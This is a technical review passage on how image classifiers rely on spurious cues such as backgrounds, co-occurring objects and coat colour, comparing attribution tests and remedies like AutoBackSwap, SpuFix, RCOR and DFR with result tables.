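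| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Under late masking, the wrong part of a face was almost as informative as the right one. A heatmap that highlights the eyes could therefore reflect evidence from the mouth. The difference is smaller for birds, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated.

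The researchers also tested chest X-rays, using a network trained on such images. They checked how often the part of an X-ray that best predicted a condition overlapped with the area radiologists had marked. The two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. Even a slight overlap counted, so both figures are generous.

The background can also affect how a network labels the object's pixels. Achara and colleagues trained segmentation networks to mark landbirds and waterbirds that had been pasted onto land or water scenes. In one training set, bird and scene matched 95% of the time, and in the other they were unrelated. One network labeled 5.7% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird after training on the unrelated set, and 12.6% after training on the matched set. The share of bird pixels mistaken for background rose much less, from 2.6% to 4.0%, so most of the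 added errors came from confusing the two kinds of bird rather than missing the birds.

Achara and colleagues then averaged the network's internal numbers over the bird's pixels only. After training on the matched set, a simple classifier could predict from a few combinations of these numbers whether the scene was land or water. Photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors showed a similar but weaker effect. A heatmap centred on the bird therefore can't rule out the water as the source of the evidence, although these results don't prove that the networks used the background information to name the animal.

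Blocking patches early reduces this risk. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention in every layer, but its supplement mentions only the last block of layers. If the blocking happened only there, background information could already have reached the patches on the object, and the method would undercount errors driven by the background.

### Removing patches before the network sees them

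Kang and colleagues avoid both mixing and visible gaps by deleting patches from the input. This works in vision transformers, which take a list of patches (called tokens) and can process a shorter list. The influence of token *k* is

Δₖ = *p* − *p*₋ₖ

where *p* is the network's confidence in the correct class with all 196 tokens, and *p*₋ₖ is its confidence without token *k*. Two indices then compare the tokens outside the object's bounding box with those inside it. One divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. For example, if deleting a piece of the table lowers the confidence in "ping-pong ball" from 0.80 to 0.60, and deleting a piece of the ball lowers it to 0.75 at most, the maximum index is 0.20/0.05, or 4.

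On ImageNet photographs that all three tested networks classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for a network trained with labels and 0.35 for DINO, a network of the same design trained mostly without them. The classes with the highest averages were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", all small objects. Small objects would tend to score somewhat higher even if the networks didn't rely on context, because the largest of 180 values outside a small box tends to exceed the largest of 16 inside it. The method also picked out watermarks.

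The result depends on the method used. Scores based on Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap, had correlations of about 0 to 0.33 with the token-based scores. In 60% to 80% of images, a test with noise agreed with the token-based method on whether the inside or outside of the object mattered more.

Deleting one token at a time can miss a large background cue. If a pasture fills 100 tokens, deleting any one leaves 99 that still show grass, so each appears unimportant. Deleting whole clusters of tokens would help. Because Kang and colleagues measure confidence in the correct class, their maps show what supports the right answer. To explain an error, a developer should measure how much higher the wrong class scores than the correct one.

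### A sequence for one misclassified image

For the brown horse labelled "cow", a developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the label and the class names.** *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, including ambiguous names such as "crane" (a bird or a machine) and pictures containing text. No change to the pasture would fix these.
2. **Look for candidate cues.** Delete clusters of patches and record how each deletion changes the lead of "cow" over "horse".
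3. **Show the horse alone**, at its original size and position, on several plain backgrounds. If the answer becomes "horse", the surroundings probably tipped the decision. If it remains "cow", the horse's appearance is enough to cause the error.
4. **Show the surroundings without the horse**, first with and then without objects such as a feeding trough. This separates co-occurring objects from the background.
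5. **Change the horse.** Recolour the coat or cover the head, first separately and then together with a change of background, in case either cue is enough.
6. **Judge the cue.** In photographs from the farms where the classifier will work, compare how often the cue appears with cows and with horses when the animal is equally visible.

Steps 2 to 5 identify what drove the error, and only step 6 bears on whether the classifier should rely on that cue. All four combinations are possible:

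| | Sound evidence on these farms | Spurious on these farms |
|---|---|---|
| Error driven by the background | Milking shed, when rails hide most of a horse that has wandered in | Pasture, where horses graze too |
| Error driven by the object | Body outline, when a distant horse looks much like a cow | Brown coat, where many horses are brown |

Even a reliable cue will cause some errors. If 49 of every 50 half-hidden animals in the shed are cows, a classifier that answers "cow" for all of them will misclassify one in 50. To find out whether the horse was such an exception, the developer has to repeat the tests on more photographs with the same cue, including some that the classifier got right. Barlow's groups of similar errors are one possible source of photographs with the same cue.

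## Which remedies suit which kind of cue

If a classifier labels a horse "cow" because of the pasture around it, a developer can change the training photographs, the training objective or the finished classifier. Most published remedies separate the object from its surroundings. They suit misleading cues in the background, such as the pasture, but not those on the object itself, such as a brown coat. They can also lower accuracy if the classifier needed the surroundings to identify the object.

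### Training without the usual surroundings

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe AutoBackSwap, which moves training objects to new backgrounds in three steps:

1. A small network, the detector, marks which patches of each photograph contain the object.
2. Another network fills the hole where the object was, which gives a complete background.
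3. During training, a program pastes each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

The label stays with the object, so the background no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, one annotator spent a little over four hours marking the birds in 287 pictures to train the detector.

Roder and Schweighofer report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the combinations of bird and background. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures show a bird on a mismatched background. With those removed, ordinary training reached 33.4%, AutoBackSwap 92.2% and the next best method 79.1%. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers from each group, fell from 90.7% to 15.1% because no mismatched pictures were left to balance. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing, AutoBackSwap's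 gain over ordinary training ranged from 0 to 38 points.

The method assumes that the foreground alone determines the label. This assumption fails for a half-hidden cow, but it holds fairly well in these datasets, where the background is meant to be uninformative. The results therefore don't measure how much the method hurts performance when the background is useful.

Roder and Schweighofer state that AutoBackSwap does not address misleading cues in the foreground. It would probably leave a collar in place, because the collar shares patches with the dog. Training the detector on masks that included only patches wholly inside the bird sharply reduced worst-group accuracy, while masks that were too generous did little harm.

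An older remedy, Core Risk Minimization, covers the surroundings with noise instead of replacing them. Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of the form

x + z ⊙ (1 − c)

As in Singla and Feizi's noise test, x is the picture and z is random noise. Here the mask c marks the core regions from Salient ImageNet, which stay clean. The network overfitted to the noise when it was always present, so Singla and colleagues left it out of some training batches. They also tried penalizing the training error's sensitivity to small changes outside the core regions.

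| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | With noise outside the core | With noise on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The combination made the network rely more on core regions without lowering ordinary accuracy. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so it doesn't show how the network would handle a real but unfamiliar background.

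Singla and colleagues wanted to revert to ordinary training when the core cues are missing, as when a flame's glare hides a matchstick. The formula does this only if the mask covers the whole picture. But they built each mask from the heatmaps of all the class's core units, even units that the picture barely activated, so a hidden matchstick probably would not have made training revert.

### Guiding the explanation

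A developer can also leave the pictures unchanged and penalise the network when its heatmap falls outside the object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this penalty changes what a network relies on or only how its heatmaps look. They pasted items of clothing onto small photographs and added a shortcut that matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. At test time, they assigned the shortcut at random.

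They compared two heatmap penalties with two kinds of altered training picture. One kind showed the clothing alone on a plain background. The other hid the clothing, and the network had to learn not to give a confident answer. The results depended on the shortcut:

- **A coloured patch in the corner.** Training on the clothing alone gave clear gains. The network became better at recognising clothing without the patch and relied less on the patch.
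- **A matching background.** Training on the clothing alone helped here too, mainly when the match was strong.
- **A colour tint over the whole picture.** The gains were weaker and less regular, because cutting out the clothing does not remove its tint. The heatmap penalties were more competitive here, but their gains were also small.

Without a shortcut, no method helped noticeably. Hiding the clothing was the least reliable method and rarely improved accuracy.

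On average, training on altered pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The heatmap penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 points. A heatmap can therefore move onto the object while the network's decisions change very little. The accuracy gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the randomised test pictures.

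The tint only roughly approximates a brown coat, because it also covers the background. A coat is on the animal itself, so penalizing the heatmap outside the animal would not stop a classifier from relying on it.

### Taking one cue out of the score

SpuFix, from Neuhaus and colleagues, needs no retraining. A network's score for a class is a constant plus the contributions of many components, some of which a person has marked as spurious. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the marked components:

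new score = old score − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

Here αₗ is the contribution of marked component l, and the sum covers all the components marked for that class. Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "bee" and 12 for "hummingbird", with 5 of the 12 coming from the feeder component. SpuFix lowers the "hummingbird" score to 7, so the answer becomes "bee".

SpuFix leaves negative contributions unchanged, so it reduces false positives on feeders but doesn't raise the score of a hummingbird photographed away from one.

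To apply SpuFix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues choose the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training pictures. The table shows the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | Change in ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 points |
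| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | None |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet-21k first | 0.910 | 0.913 | None |

The gain was largest in the network that Neuhaus and colleagues had used to find the cues, and very small in the ConvNeXt-L. The first network also lost accuracy, which they consider a rather good sign because in classes such as "puck" the object is often missing from the cropped test picture. Their argument is fair if the classifier should report only what is visible, but the ice rink was useful evidence if the classifier should find photographs taken where there is a puck, even one outside the frame.

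The formula does not depend on where the cue is, so a developer could in principle mark a component for brown coats. Neuhaus and colleagues marked only components that mainly showed something other than the object, so they have no results for components like this one.

### Choosing between the object and the whole picture

RCOR, from Janouskova and colleagues, keeps the background available. A detector proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each an objectness score w, which measures how much the box looks like an object of any kind. A classifier then labels each crop with a confidence p. RCOR selects the crop with the highest w × p and uses its label if

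w(crop) × p(crop) > w(max) × p(whole picture)

where w(max) is the highest objectness score of any box. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole picture. If the selected crop also has the highest objectness score, the two weights cancel and the more confident prediction wins.

For a half-hidden cow, the crop might give "horse" with a confidence of 0.45 and the whole picture "cow" with 0.90, so RCOR outputs "cow". For a fully visible horse in a pasture, the crop might give "horse" with 0.95 and the whole picture "cow" with 0.80, so RCOR outputs "horse".

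| Photographs | ConvNeXt, whole picture | ConvNeXt, RCOR | SigLIP2, whole picture | SigLIP2, RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 65.9% |

RCOR improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds, whereas using only crops lowered SigLIP2's accuracy on ImageNet by five points. Much of RCOR's gain on the animals may come from enlarging them, as with the crops alone.

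The rule fails when a misleading background makes the classifier very confident. On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole pictures, while a version trained on crops scored 94.3% on crops. RCOR, which chooses between the two predictions, scored 83.0%, 11 points below the crop-trained version, because the whole-picture prediction was sometimes wrong but more confident.

RCOR doesn't help with a brown coat either, because the coat appears in both the crop and the whole picture.

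### Examples that break the link

For a cue inside the object, the best results come from training on photographs in which the cue and the label disagree. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared several methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is linked to gender. Worst-group accuracy was 44.8% with ordinary training, 89.9% with DFR, and 87.6% with Group DRO, which trains the network to reduce its error on the worst group. DFR and Group DRO both need photographs labelled by gender as well as hair colour, including enough blond men.

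Alavi also tried to avoid these labels by having an image editor change the suspected cue. This worked to some extent on backgrounds but failed on CelebA, where the cue is a person's gender, which an editor cannot change separately from the rest of the picture. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for the same training without edits. Automatic checks rejected the gender edit in one run and every edit in the other two.

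Editing the object is also risky because it can change what the label refers to. In one test, Alavi pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited training pictures and kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

To correct a classifier's reliance on a brown coat as a sign of a cow, a developer would need photographs of black-and-white cows and brown horses. An overemphasised feature such as a purse's buckle needs more care, because the classifier will learn to ignore buckles if they are equally common among purses and other objects in the new training set. Training on the proportions expected in use would let the classifier still treat a buckle as evidence of a purse.

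### Removing one shortcut can expose another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that methods which suppress one shortcut often make a network rely more on another. In its dataset, UrbanCars, the task is to distinguish urban cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. Each picture also has an urban or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

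Li and colleagues measured accuracy separately for pictures in which only the background was unusual, only the second object was unusual, or both were. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the last case, so it may not show when a method improves results for one shortcut and worsens them for the other.

They found a similar trade-off in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to test pictures raised accuracy on "carton" by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for a network trained on repainted pictures to rely less on texture. However, the watermark lowered accuracy across all classes by 27 points for the ordinary network and 17 for the other, so the evidence for a trade-off here is mixed.

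Later tests support the main finding. Alavi tested a method that trains a network twice, the second time giving extra weight to pictures it got wrong the first time. On UrbanCars, the method closed the gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual second objects to 16.4 points. Alavi also added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds where only the watermark was misleading. Training on random watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose in both cases, and it reached 98.2% when Alavi randomised both cues.

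Alavi explains this with a hypothetical classifier that adds up scores for an image's cues, then labels the image "cow" if the total is above zero and "horse" if it is below. A cow's head adds 3 and a horse's head subtracts 3. A brown coat adds 3.5 and any other coat subtracts 3.5. A pasture adds 2.5 and any other scene subtracts 2.5.

| Photograph | Total | Total without the scene |
|---|---|---|
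| Black-and-white cow on a pasture | +2 (cow) | −0.5 (horse) |
| Black-and-white cow in a barn | −3 (horse) | −0.5 (horse) |
| Brown horse on a pasture | +3 (cow) | +0.5 (cow) |
| Brown horse in a stable | −2 (horse) | +0.5 (cow) |

Removing the scene corrects neither of the two errors and adds two new ones. The classifier gives the coat the same weight as before, but the scene no longer outweighs it in the first and last photographs. In other cases the weight on the misleading cue can grow, as in Khani and Liang's linear example. A wider gap in accuracy doesn't show whether that weight grew or the classifier only lost the background that had outweighed the cue.

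*MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, also suggests that a network may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is present, but notes that such interactions are still poorly understood. Li and colleagues propose training against several known shortcuts together, which still leaves unknown ones. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that tests usually check only whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, and that researchers rarely compare similar methods.

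### When the diagnosis is wrong

The table of cows and horses shows the effect of replacing backgrounds when the coat is the main problem. Removing the coat's influence instead would correct all four photographs, because the head's 3 points outweigh the scene's 2.5. In Alavi's model, a developer only has to remove enough shortcuts that the object's reliable cues outweigh the rest.

The opposite mistake is to suppress a background that the classifier needs. In the milking shed, a classifier that labeled every half-hidden animal "cow" was wrong about only one in 50. If the developer responds to that error by training the classifier to ignore the shed, and the visible hide fits a cow and a horse equally well, the classifier will have to guess and will mislabel about 25 in 50.

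On Hard ImageNet, where objects are often small, SigLIP2's accuracy fell from 74.4% on whole pictures to 57.3% on crops. Janouskova and colleagues attribute much of this drop to crops of the wrong region, so the missing context may explain only part of it. RCOR limited the loss to 1.3 points because it could still use the whole picture.

The last table matches each remedy to the three places where a misleading cue can be. DFR's figures are worst-group accuracies from Alavi's tests.

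| Remedy | Cue in the object | Co-occurring object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | Leaves it in place | Can remove separate objects, but evidence is missing | Strong gains on artificial datasets |
| Core Risk Minimization | Leaves it in place if the mask covers it | Helps under noise, with no separate figures | Helps under noise, with no separate figures |
| Training on the object alone | Weak gains for a tint over the whole picture; no evidence for a cue only on the object | Clear gains for a corner patch; no evidence for real objects | Gains when the link is strong |
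| Heatmap penalties | Nothing outside the object to penalise; evidence is missing | Small gains for a corner patch; no evidence for real objects | Small, inconsistent gains |
| SpuFix | Possible in principle, but evidence is missing | Fewer false positives, with no separate figures | Fewer false positives, with no separate figures |
| RCOR | Leaves it in place | Keeps attached objects; evidence is missing for others | Gains on rare backgrounds, unless the classifier is confidently wrong |
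| DFR, with labelled counterexamples | 45% to 90% for gender and hair colour; no evidence for overemphasised parts | 20% to 87% on UrbanCars, together with the background | 74% to 92% on Waterbirds |
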